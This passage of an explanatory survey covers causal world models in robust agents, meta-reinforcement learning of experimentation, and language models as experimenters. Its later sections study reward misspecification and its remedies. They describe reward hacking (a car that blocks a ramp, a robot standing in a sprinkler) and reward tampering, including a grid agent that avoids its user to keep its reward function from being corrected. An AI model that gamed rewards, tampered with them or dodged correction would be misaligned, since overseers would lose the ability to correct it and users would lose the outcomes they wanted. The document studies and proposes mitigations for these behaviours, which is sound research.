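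*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a detailed walk through the argument, identifies three further conditions that the proof for imperfect agents appears to need but doesn't state. The agent must give a definite answer each time, its switching points must shift only slightly, and its regret must be low after every observation, not just on average. The last is probably the most important. An agent that rarely saw a high barometer reading could respond badly to one with little effect on its average score, so low average regret would not show what it knew about that case. Erratic answers near the switching point matter less when there are only two options, because the agent must still answer correctly outside the permitted range.

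### When the agent changes its environment

The original theorem covers only agents that don't change their environment, such as a weather forecaster, which excludes most reinforcement learning agents. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, considers this a serious restriction because it leaves only a very limited set of tasks. Richens and Everitt expected that later work could remove the restriction, since they used it mainly to simplify the proof.

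Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. "Mediation" means that the agent's action affects its utility through the environment. A workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives the example of an agent that controls a lawn sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass. The agent knows the month, gains utility when the grass is wet and loses some for using the sprinkler.

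The method still relies on switching points, where the agent changes its answer. In one worked example, the agent scores 1 for matching a hidden variable, and it switches when the experimenter forces the variable to the opposite value two-sevenths of the time. The agent's original answer must therefore be right with probability 0.7 when the experimenter doesn't intervene, because 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5, the point at which both answers have the same expected score.

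The workshop version's algorithm requires the experimenter to know in advance which variables the decision directly affects, and exactly how. In the sprinkler example, the experimenter must already know how likely the grass is to be wet with the sprinkler on or off, with or without rain. The algorithm can then recover how the month affects the rain. The experimenter must therefore supply the effects of the agent's own actions, which Schulte and Poupart's theorem shows an agent can learn from experience. The algorithm also assumes that the agent acts optimally under every intervention.

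Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the approach to sequences of decisions and to environments with several agents. Under certain conditions, one robust agent is enough to recover the full model and calculate the best policies for the others. In an interview for AIhub's *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli suggests that a model from a well-trained rover might speed up the training of a drone in the same environment. But Ceriscioli says the existing algorithm is mainly theoretical and no version yet scales to practical use.

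### New goals in the same environment

An agent can also be versatile by pursuing many goals in a fixed environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for such agents. Here a "world model" is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

Suppose a button sometimes opens a door. The agent's first move commits it to one of two goals, either that the door opens on at most k of the next 100 presses or that it opens on more than k. An agent that maximizes its chance of success will pick the more likely goal. As in the rain problem, we can repeat the choice with different values of k. The value at which the agent switches goals shows roughly how often the button works.

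The theorem applies to agents that can achieve goals made up of as many as n subgoals. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probabilities is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51 and 0.05 when n = 201. Agents that plan further ahead must therefore have more accurate knowledge. An agent that cares only about the next step is an exception, because its policy can be optimal and reveal nothing about these probabilities.

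Richens and colleagues tested this on agents trained on records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer records could handle longer goals. The average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem suggests, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this requirement.

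Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. If two variables change together within a single time step, the transition probabilities usually don't show which one affects the other. An agent can plan well without knowing this as long as the environment keeps working the same way, but it would need to know if somebody else started setting one of the variables directly. For example, a dog that never touched the barometer could plan its walks without knowing whether pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure, but it would need to know if a neighbour started pushing the needle.

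### An agent that nobody tells

*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, the most detailed published criticism, objects that the theorem's agent receives the intervention as an input. Real agents have to detect changes through their senses, which are part of the environment. In the rain problem, the agent sees nothing, yet it adjusts its forecast to the exact fraction of days that the experimenter has forced.

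One of the theorem's authors replied in a comment that coping with a change is harder for an agent that doesn't know about it. An agent that keeps its regret low using only its senses would still do so if told about the change, because it could ignore the information. The theorem therefore applies to that agent too.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't make such agents any more common. If nobody told the forecaster about the forced dry days, it would keep predicting rain, however well it understood the weather. An agent that has only its observations to go on can be robust only to changes that affect those observations. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) develops a more realistic framework, in which the agent uses its observations to keep updating its estimate of which interventions have occurred.

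### A recoverable model and a model in use

The same critical summary argues that "world model" is a misleading name for what the theorem recovers, because it suggests a part of the agent that represents the world and that the agent consults when it decides. The theorem concerns only behaviour, so a program that looked up each answer in a table would yield the same causal network as one that reasoned its way to the same answers.

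The network also depends on the observer's choice of variables. The summary gives the example of questioning a person or a language model about health, first in terms of sodium intake and blood pressure, then in terms of diet and life expectancy. The two sets of questions would produce different networks, and there is no reason to think either network matches how the person or model represents health internally.

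This is compatible with Richens and Everitt's description of the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which means that each can be calculated from the other. Richens and colleagues add that their later theorem proves that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Some of the disagreement is about the term "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply it to everything from video generators to learned simulators.

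To find out whether a network uses such a model, we have to look inside it. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is evidence that the network uses the representation. No theorem about behaviour can provide such evidence, but this experiment covers only one network and a simple game.

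### What the training data must contain

The theorem assumes the agent is already robust and does not show that any training method produces such an agent. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn causes, because an agent that hasn't learned them will do badly in some of those environments. But they say this incentive is not enough if the training data don't determine the causal model.

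In slides for a talk on the paper, Richens and Everitt describe a medical assistant trained on patients' symptoms, treatments and diseases. Most of these patients took painkillers because they felt ill, so taking painkillers was a sign of illness. A new user takes them every day because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. The assistant must recognize that, for this user, taking painkillers does not indicate a new illness. To do so, it needs to know that illness leads to taking painkillers and not the other way round.

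Records of two variables are usually consistent with either one causing the other. If neither the training data nor any other information settles the direction, no algorithm can guarantee low regret under every change, however large the network. The objection about CoinRun's training levels is an example of this limit. The theorem is therefore a reason for designers to collect data from varied environments.

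### The causes of a wrong reward

The utility in the theorem is whatever score the agent keeps high, and the proof still holds if that score is the wrong one. Suppose the forecaster's score comes from a rain gauge so close to a lawn sprinkler that a dry day with the sprinkler on counts as rain. To keep its regret low under every change, the forecaster has to learn how both rain and the sprinkler affect the gauge, and predict "rain" on dry days when it expects the sprinkler to run. An experimenter could recover a correct causal network from these forecasts, even though they would mislead anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

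If the forecaster also controlled the sprinkler, and water were free, the best policy would be to predict rain every day and turn the sprinkler on. This is reward hacking, and robustness makes it worse, because a robust agent would fill the gauge in every environment where that was possible.

Richens and Everitt's converse result implies that the robust forecaster's causal network would still be enough to work out good policies for other utilities that depend on the same variables, including a correct score for forecasting rain. But the designers would have to notice that the gauge was faulty and supply that score themselves. The theorem also guarantees only that the agent knows what influences its own score. If the designers cared about flooding in the next valley, but flooding didn't affect the gauge, the agent could be perfectly robust without knowing anything about floods.

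## Agents trained to run experiments

Richens and Everitt's theorem does not show how training could produce an agent that copes with every change. One approach is to change the causes so often that no fixed habit works. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues gave an agent a new causal network in every episode and found that it could learn to experiment when trained with ordinary reward (*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

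### A new network in every episode

Each network had five variables. Arrows between them had a weight of 1 or −1, and a variable's value was the weighted sum of its parents' values plus a little noise. One variable without parents was always hidden, so it could act as a confounder.

An episode lasted five steps. In the first four, the agent gathered information and earned nothing. In the fifth, the quiz, the environment set one of the four visible variables to −5 and told the agent which one. The agent then picked a variable and received its value as the reward. Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, because the other three variables average 0. Avoiding the variable at −5 is enough to earn an average of 0. To do better, the agent has to know which variables the intervention raises.

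The agent was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and it learned with a policy-gradient algorithm closely related to A2C. The researchers then froze its parameters and tested it on 408 causal networks whose structures had not appeared in training, so it could learn about each one only by using its memory within the episode. This approach is called *meta-reinforcement learning* because slow learning from reward produces an agent that can learn quickly.

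The researchers compared the agents with a baseline that knows every correlation in the network exactly but treats the quiz as an observation. Suppose B = −A + noise, and A varies as much as the noise does. In the undisturbed network, a B of −5 would be a sign that A was high. Half of B's variation comes from A, so

E[A | B = −5] = 2.5 and E[A | do(B = −5)] = 0

The baseline expects 2.5 from picking A and gets 0 on average. No strategy based on correlations alone can beat this baseline.

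| What the agent could do before the quiz | Result |
|---|---|
| Watch the undisturbed network | Worse than selective watching, but better with more data |
| Choose a variable and see a case in which it happened to equal 5 | Beat the correlation baseline (p = 0.00006), but only when the variable in the quiz had parents |
| Set a variable to 5 | Beat selective watching clearly when there was a hidden confounder (p = 0.00001), marginally overall (p = 0.06) |
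| Set a variable to 5, then answer what would have happened under the quiz's intervention, with the same noise | Beat the previous agent (p = 0.00002), but only when several variables would otherwise have tied |

(Here p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two were equally good.) The advantages appeared in the cases where causal reasoning should help, which is better evidence of such reasoning than a higher average score.

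An agent could beat the correlation baseline by watching because observations can be enough to work out an effect when nothing important is hidden, as with the formula for adjusting for age in the clinic. Training had also taught the agent what these networks were like. For example, the researchers generated them with arrows running only from earlier variables to later ones, so if the agent saw the variables in that order, it could have learned the direction of every possible arrow in advance.

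Agents that chose their own interventions also did better than agents that intervened at random. A sensible plan is to set each of the four visible variables once, but four random interventions do this only about 9% of the time.

### A shortcut through the quiz

*Meta-reinforcement learning of causal strategies* (Dasgupta, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same group, describes an easier way to pass the quiz. The agent set variables to 5, and the quiz set them to −5. Effects in these networks are proportional, so the values in the quiz are roughly the negatives of those the agent saw when it set the same variable itself. An agent that has tried all four variables can recall the relevant trial and pick whichever variable was lowest in that trial.

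This is still causal knowledge, because the agent is using the results of interventions, but it doesn't require the agent to work out the network. The first paper also reports a test with curved effects, in which a parent with value X contributes X + X². This doesn't rule out the shortcut, since X + X² is 30 when X is 5 and 20 when X is −5. The agent would only have to pick the variable that had been highest.

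The follow-up also found that agents with the same architecture differed in how causal their learned strategies were, depending on the data available in their environment. Agents that could intervene came close to the best possible score, even with hidden confounders.

### Learning from recordings of experiments

These agents acted throughout their training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether agents need to do so. They wrote an expert program that sets each of five variables in turn, then uses the results to raise a target variable as far as possible. Their agent learned only by imitating recordings of this expert. It took no actions and received no reward during training.

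In the recordings, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to raise E. The agent experimented on the new network, found the unfamiliar link and used it, earning close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the optimal ones than to those of any of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations.

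The agent performed much worse when the researchers replaced the experiments with passive observation in both training and testing. It therefore needed to act to learn about a new network, but not to learn how to experiment.

The recordings, however, showed interventions and their results rather than ordinary observations, so the agent was like a student reading lab reports. They also avoided the problem with Schulte and Poupart's coach, because the expert chose its experiments without using information hidden from the learner.

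The agent handled new network structures better when the recordings were more varied. The main experiment used 1,277 structures. With 428, the agent did less well, and with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of overfitting.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In its game, the rewarded object was the odd one out in colour, shape or texture, and the model had to experiment to find out which feature determined the reward. After four worked examples covering two of the features, it could discover that the third determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

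Explanations also helped with a problem like CoinRun's. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents on data in which the correct object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agents could not tell from the data which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when the unique colour, shape and texture no longer belonged to the same object. Explanations mentioning colour or texture had the corresponding effect. The researchers still expect agents that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies than agents that only learn passively.

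### Rewarding an agent for exposing mistakes

An agent can also earn reward for running the experiment itself. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, pair an agent with a separate causal model that predicts each feature of the environment from the features one step earlier. In their example of how such a model can go wrong, a rooster has always crowed before sunrise, so the model uses the crowing to predict the sunrise.

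The method first fits the model to the data the agent has collected and draws an arrow wherever one feature strongly predicts another. It then tests an arrow by rewarding the agent for breaking the pattern. If high values of one feature predict high values of another, the agent earns reward for making the first as high and the second as low as possible. In the example, it would be rewarded for getting a rooster to crow at midnight. The agent learns to do this through ordinary reinforcement learning, and the researchers refit the model with the new data included.

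Volodin and colleagues define the best causal model as the one that does least badly against the most awkward policy:

G* = arg min_G max_π L_π(G)

Here L_π(G) is the prediction error of model G on the data that policy π produces. Random behaviour may take far too long to find informative data. In one of the paper's examples, the informative state lies at the end of a chain of n correct choices, and a random policy reaches it with probability of roughly 1 in 2ⁿ. For a chain of 20, that is about once in a million episodes.

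In a small grid world with keys, chests and a lamp, the method produced better causal models than data from random behaviour or from an agent trained on the game's own reward. This fits the corridor experiments, where a successful routine stopped producing evidence of why it worked. However, the researchers chose the model's features by hand. The causal knowledge also ends up in the model, so the agent's policy may not contain any.

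*Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) compares interventions with passive observations in a controlled task. Interventions recovered the whole causal graph, while the same number of additional observations left the direction of six arrows undecided. Targeting the interventions did not reduce the amount of data needed compared with intervening on each variable in turn.

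### Language models as experimenters

Recent work has mostly moved to language models that can choose experiments and read the results. A common task comes from developmental psychology. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it, and the player has to find out which objects are blickets and whether one is enough or all must be present. With four objects, there are 2⁴ sets of blickets and two rules, so there are 32 hypotheses. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) found that people and the stronger models both narrowed these down with well-chosen tests, and that both needed more tests when all the blickets had to be present. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), every agent scored 100% on the basic rules, so the researchers built harder versions.

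Performance falls when the system has more interacting parts. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models study an imaginary crystal whose properties affect one another, then predict the frequency of a second crystal. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), models receive a small, noisy table of numbers and a few interventions, and must produce the causal graph. Both papers score the graph with F1, which is 1 only if the model finds every true arrow and adds no false ones.

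| Test and method | F1 from observations only | F1 with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, six variables: GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Deb and colleagues, four to seven variables: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Same test: GPT-5.4 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Same test: PC, a classical algorithm, with a simple rule for choosing interventions | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Same test: random graphs | 0.24 | – |

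Interventions helped GPT-5.2 a great deal with the crystals, but they helped neither language model in the second test. The classical algorithm left an arrow undirected when it was unsure, while the language models tended to choose a direction and were often wrong. The two tests differ in many ways, so the table doesn't show which model is better at running experiments. Developers have also released stronger models since.

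GPT-5.2 predicted the second crystal's frequency correctly 92% of the time from observations alone, even though it understood the crystal least in that condition, compared with 80% when it could also intervene. Yang and colleagues also found that models often stopped too soon. Successful and failed runs both left about half of the permitted interventions unused, and failed runs tended to end with a theory that contradicted the model's own data. Requiring models to check their theories against the data raised accuracy from 48% to 60% on four-variable problems.

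*CausalGame* (2026) tests for similar errors in games with misleading data. In one game, the agent designs drones but sees only those that survive. None of the models tested showed reliable causal reasoning.

### Does training make them better at it?

Most of these studies test models that are already trained, so they provide little evidence about what reinforcement learning adds. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, however, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to choose interventions. They gave it the causal graph in advance, so only the strength and form of each effect remained unknown.

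At each step the model proposes four interventions. The method tries each one on a copy of the learner, the program that estimates the effects, and scores each proposal mainly by how much it reduces the learner's error. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to favor the best proposal over the worst. On a five-variable problem, the median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard Bayesian method of designing experiments. The trained model aimed 99.8% of its interventions at the direct causes of variables with several causes, as theory recommends.

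PPO reached only 2.08 with the same reward. Cooper and Velasquez attribute this to the reward shrinking about 500-fold as the learner improves, which leaves PPO's value estimates out of date. DPO uses only the ranking of the proposals, which stays fairly stable. Some of ACE's advantage may come from trying four experiments before choosing one, which is easy in a simulator but expensive in a laboratory. The result shows that training on the outcomes of experiments can work, but it is not a success for standard reinforcement learning.

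*CauSight* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that reads images, rewarding it for each correct causal arrow it reports. But the model cannot intervene, so the training doesn't teach it to experiment.

### What the training paid for

The main objection to the 2019 result is that the task rewarded causal inference. Every episode had a new network, and the quiz was about an intervention. An agent with a fixed habit could score about 0 at best, so the only thing worth learning was how to find out what caused what. In their follow-up, Dasgupta and colleagues themselves attribute the agents' abilities to an environment that "rewards and permits causal reasoning".

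The result shows that reward can produce causal learning without anyone programming in the rules of causal inference, which was an open question in 2019. It doesn't show that agents usually learn this way. The CoinRun agents trained with a broadly similar policy-gradient algorithm, but running right worked in every training level, so they could earn reward without investigating what caused it. The tasks probably explain most of the difference.

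The objection applies less to language models, because the text they learn from contains many experiments, bug reports and explanations that nobody wrote to teach them causal inference. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models' ability to experiment may come from such text. But a task can involve many experiments without requiring the agent to find the cause.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on simulated organisms, each with 20 genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The models could experiment, then had to name the fault and propose a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty to health, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. A treatment can work by changing a gene downstream of the fault, which compensates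 for the fault without correcting it.

When an organism had several plausible faults that experiments could tell apart, the models ran at least one experiment that distinguished them in 91% of sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. Gogleva and colleagues then showed the models complete records of experiments. When the researchers told the models what results each of two possible faults would produce, the models identified the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out the expected results themselves, their accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%.

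Nobody trained these models on the organisms, so the study doesn't show what reward would have taught them. But rewarding Opus for naming the fault would have given it an incentive to improve its diagnoses, while rewarding it for curing the organism would not, because it would have received full marks on all 20 organisms, including the nine it misdiagnosed.

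## Hand-written rewards that only approximate the goal

In nearly all the experiments so far, the reward measured what the researchers wanted, so learning more about what caused the reward could only help an agent. That changes when a designer writes a reward that only approximates the goal. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt made the first systematic study of such rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards and trained agents of increasing capability on each. In five of the nine, the more capable agents scored worse on the true reward.

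### Nine faulty rewards

The study used four simulated settings. In one, the agent drives a few cars in highway traffic. In another, it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In a third, it doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the last, it plays *Riverraid*, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river and shooting enemies.

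| Setting and goal | Fault in the proxy reward | Did larger networks do worse on the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short commutes, gentle driving | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
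| COVID: balance health, economy and politics | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| *Riverraid*: play well and move smoothly | Too little weight on smoothness | No |
| *Riverraid*: score points | Reward for surviving without shooting | No |
| Diabetes: low cost of treatment | Health risk replaces cost | Yes, without a sudden drop |

Wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, while measuring a different quantity did harm in three out of four. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference is to be expected, because a reward with slightly wrong weights still gives the agent some incentive to attend to everything on the designer's list.

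The researchers varied network size by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, but they also tested other kinds of capability. Letting the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information about infections, had a similar but smaller effect. In *Riverraid*, larger networks did well despite the underweighted smoothness term, but with longer training, both rewards rose at first and then the true reward fell. A "no" in the table therefore doesn't mean that a proxy is safe under every kind of capability increase.

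### The car that never merges

The clearest failure occurs in a task where cars join a highway from an on-ramp. The agent controls the acceleration of some of the cars and observes the position and speed of those cars and their neighbours. The designers want short commutes but reward average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the highway traffic a little, while larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and stay there.

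An example with invented numbers shows why this earns a higher reward. Suppose 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp each have 3,000 metres to go. If the ramp car merges, all 21 cars drive at 25 metres per second and arrive after 120 seconds. If it stays put, the highway cars drive at 30 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds.

| | Average speed | Average commute |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp car merges | 25 m/s | 120 s |
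| Ramp car waits for T seconds or more | (20 × 30 + 0) / 21 = 28.6 m/s | At least (20 × 100 + T) / 21 s |

The average speed is higher from the moment the ramp car starts waiting. The average commute becomes worse once the car has waited for 520 seconds, and it keeps getting worse the longer the car waits. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator and measured a true reward of −2,280 for a policy that imitated ordinary human driving, and −57,380, about 25 times worse, for an agent trained on average speed alone.

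Pan and colleagues call the abrupt drops *phase transitions* but don't explain why they happen. Merging and blocking the ramp are quite different strategies, so a network that becomes able to find the blocking strategy may well switch to it all at once. The abruptness makes the drops hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller networks.

The researchers therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it would rank a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. Three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71% on the blocked ramp, and 45%, 60% and 88% on the COVID reward without political cost. Every detector did poorly on at least one task.

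### Why the proxy looked reasonable

High average speed goes with short commutes only in ordinary traffic. The car stopped on the ramp raises average speed without shortening commutes, much as the button raised the barometer reading without changing the air pressure. People hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a designer who checked the proxy against records of ordinary driving would find nothing wrong.

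A positive correlation between proxy and true reward gives little protection against reward hacking. Pan and colleagues computed this correlation over 30 runs, both for agents at the start of training and for agents at their best proxy score. It was usually lower for the trained agents but still clearly positive, even in cases of reward hacking. The exception was average speed at the merge, where the correlation was negative. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for the same pair of rewards. The two results are compatible because Pan and colleagues compared whole runs by their own agents, while Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments of human-like driving.

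The definition of a proxy that Laidlaw and colleagues use makes it possible to say how far an agent can safely move away from ordinary behaviour. Let P be the proxy reward and T the true reward, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy's correlation with the true reward is then

r = E_base[P × T]

and it must be greater than 0. For any other policy π, they prove that

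gain in T ≥ (gain in P − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

where both gains are relative to the base policy. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies spend their time:

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_base)² / μ_base

Here μ is the share of time a policy spends taking a given action in a given state, with later steps counting for less. Suppose the new policy spends 10% of its time on one state-action pair. This adds 0.81 to χ² if the base policy spent 1% of its time on that pair, and about 100 if it spent 0.01%. χ² is meant to penalise behaviour that is rare under the base policy, because nobody has checked the proxy there.

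The proof uses the difference P − rT, which has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. A change of policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So the gain in P minus r times the gain in T is at most √((1 − r²) χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy gains 1.5 in proxy reward. If χ² is 4, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = 0.375. If χ² is 9 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound is −0.375, so the policy may be worse than the one it replaced.

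The bound covers only policies that do only what the base policy sometimes does. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero, so a designer relying on it would have no reason to leave the base policy. A designer who can't compute the true reward will also have to guess r.

### Limiting where the agent goes

The bound suggests training the agent on the proxy minus a penalty for χ². Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but theirs usually compares the *actions* the two policies would take in each state, using KL divergence, rather than the states they visit. The two comparisons are equivalent for a model that gives a single answer to a prompt, but they can differ greatly over a long sequence of actions.

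Suppose a room has a one-way door, and at each step the base policy has a 1% chance of going through it and the new policy has a 2% chance. Their actions are nearly identical at every step, yet after 50 steps the base policy has left the room 39% of the time and the new one 64% of the time. If the proxy is wrong about what lies behind the door, a penalty on differences in actions barely reflects the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no penalty from a broad family based on action differences can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their diabetes simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step similarly leads to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

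They tested both kinds of penalty in the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
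| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with the usual penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Both penalties stopped the collapse. The χ² penalty did better than the usual one in all four settings, and in the diabetes simulation it achieved most of the possible improvement while the usual penalty achieved none. It helped much less in the pandemic setting, where the base policy was far from the best one, so a penalty for moving away from it would hold the agent back.

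These results are for the best penalty strength, though, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward. A designer with only a proxy can't do that, and the choice matters. In the traffic simulator, a penalty at a quarter of the best strength gave a true reward of −54,350, nearly as bad as no penalty.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, attack the problem from the other side. Their agent trains against the worst reward function that still has correlation r with the proxy, on the assumption that the true reward is somewhere in that set. With P and T scaled as before, the guaranteed gain becomes

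r × (gain in P) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in P)²)

In the example with a χ² of 4, this comes to 0.41 instead of 0.375. The method had better worst-case returns than the χ² penalty in five environments, and its average reward was higher and steadier across a wide range of correlations. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which lets a designer see which weights would hurt the policy most. Neither version offers protection in states that the base policy never visits, where the worst reward consistent with the correlation can be arbitrarily bad.

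### Repairing the reward

Staying close to a base policy is unattractive if the base policy is poor. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written reward and add a learned correction:

new reward = proxy reward + correction

One method trains an agent on the current reward, then obtains a preference between a run by this agent and a run by a reference policy. If the current reward ranks the two runs wrongly, the method favors lowering the reward for the worse run over raising it for the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high somewhere. It then trains a new agent on the corrected reward and repeats these steps.

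The agent's exploit thus provides evidence that ordinary behaviour did not. One comparison between a blocked ramp and a normal merge gives more information about average speed than any number of comparisons between normal merges. On Pan and colleagues' benchmark, the method matched or beat every alternative the researchers tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons. However, a simulated judge with access to the true reward made these comparisons. Real people might not notice what is wrong with a run, which is also a problem for rewards learned entirely from human judgements.

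*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) instead gives less weight to a reward when several value estimates disagree about an action or when simulated annotators disagree about its reward. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. The method assumes that rewards are most likely to be wrong where there is disagreement. This is doubtful for the blocked ramp, since annotators who all measured average speed would agree perfectly.

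### Agents that can change their own reward

The traffic agent exploits a badly chosen measure but leaves the measuring process alone. An agent with more options might interfere with the process itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this *reward tampering* and analyses it with *causal influence diagrams*, which are causal graphs in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and others are the quantities it maximizes. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because the effect may be zero.

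In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds in the goal area. By mistake, the agent's reward function starts out paying for rocks and charging for diamonds. The user will correct this if the agent walks past. There are also two tiles that switch the payment for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them. The diagram contains two routes to reward:

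action → positions of rocks and diamonds → reward

action → reward function → reward

The user benefits only from the first. An ideal reward maximizer would use both, setting both rewards to +1 and then collecting everything.

One way to cut the second route is to have the agent score its predictions of the future with the reward function it has *now*. Stepping on the tiles would change its later reward function, but the current one would be doing the scoring, so nothing would be gained. However, an agent that foresees its own later behaviour has a new route:

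action → later reward function → later action → positions → reward by the current function

The agent now has an incentive to protect its reward function, even from the user, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. To remove this incentive too, the designers can make the agent plan as if all its later actions would serve its current reward function, even though they won't. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles, so it walks past the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

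The argument assumes, among other things, that nothing else in the world responds to the agent's reward function. If other agents could read it, changing it might win their cooperation, and the agent would again have an incentive to change it.

An agent can also tamper with the *input* to the reward function. In a second version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera, and a reward function that counts visible diamonds will count them as real. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, since an agent that predicts its future observations well has to keep track of which diamonds are fake. The designers would then have to interpret those beliefs correctly. All of this analysis concerns ideal agents, and Everitt and colleagues leave developing and testing practical algorithms to later work.

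Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, apply the same idea to a system that recommends content and earns reward when users engage with it. The system can increase engagement by making better recommendations or by changing the user's mood and preferences. A *path-specific objective* calculates the reward as if the system's choices had no effect on mood or preferences. The system may still change what people want, and echo chambers may still form, but it earns no extra reward by aiming for such changes.

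In the blocked-ramp case, the agent can affect its reward only through the path the designers intended, in which its action changes how cars move and so changes their average speed. Cutting that path would leave the agent with no way to affect its reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat choosing a good reward function as a separate problem, which their designs do not solve.

### When knowing more makes things worse

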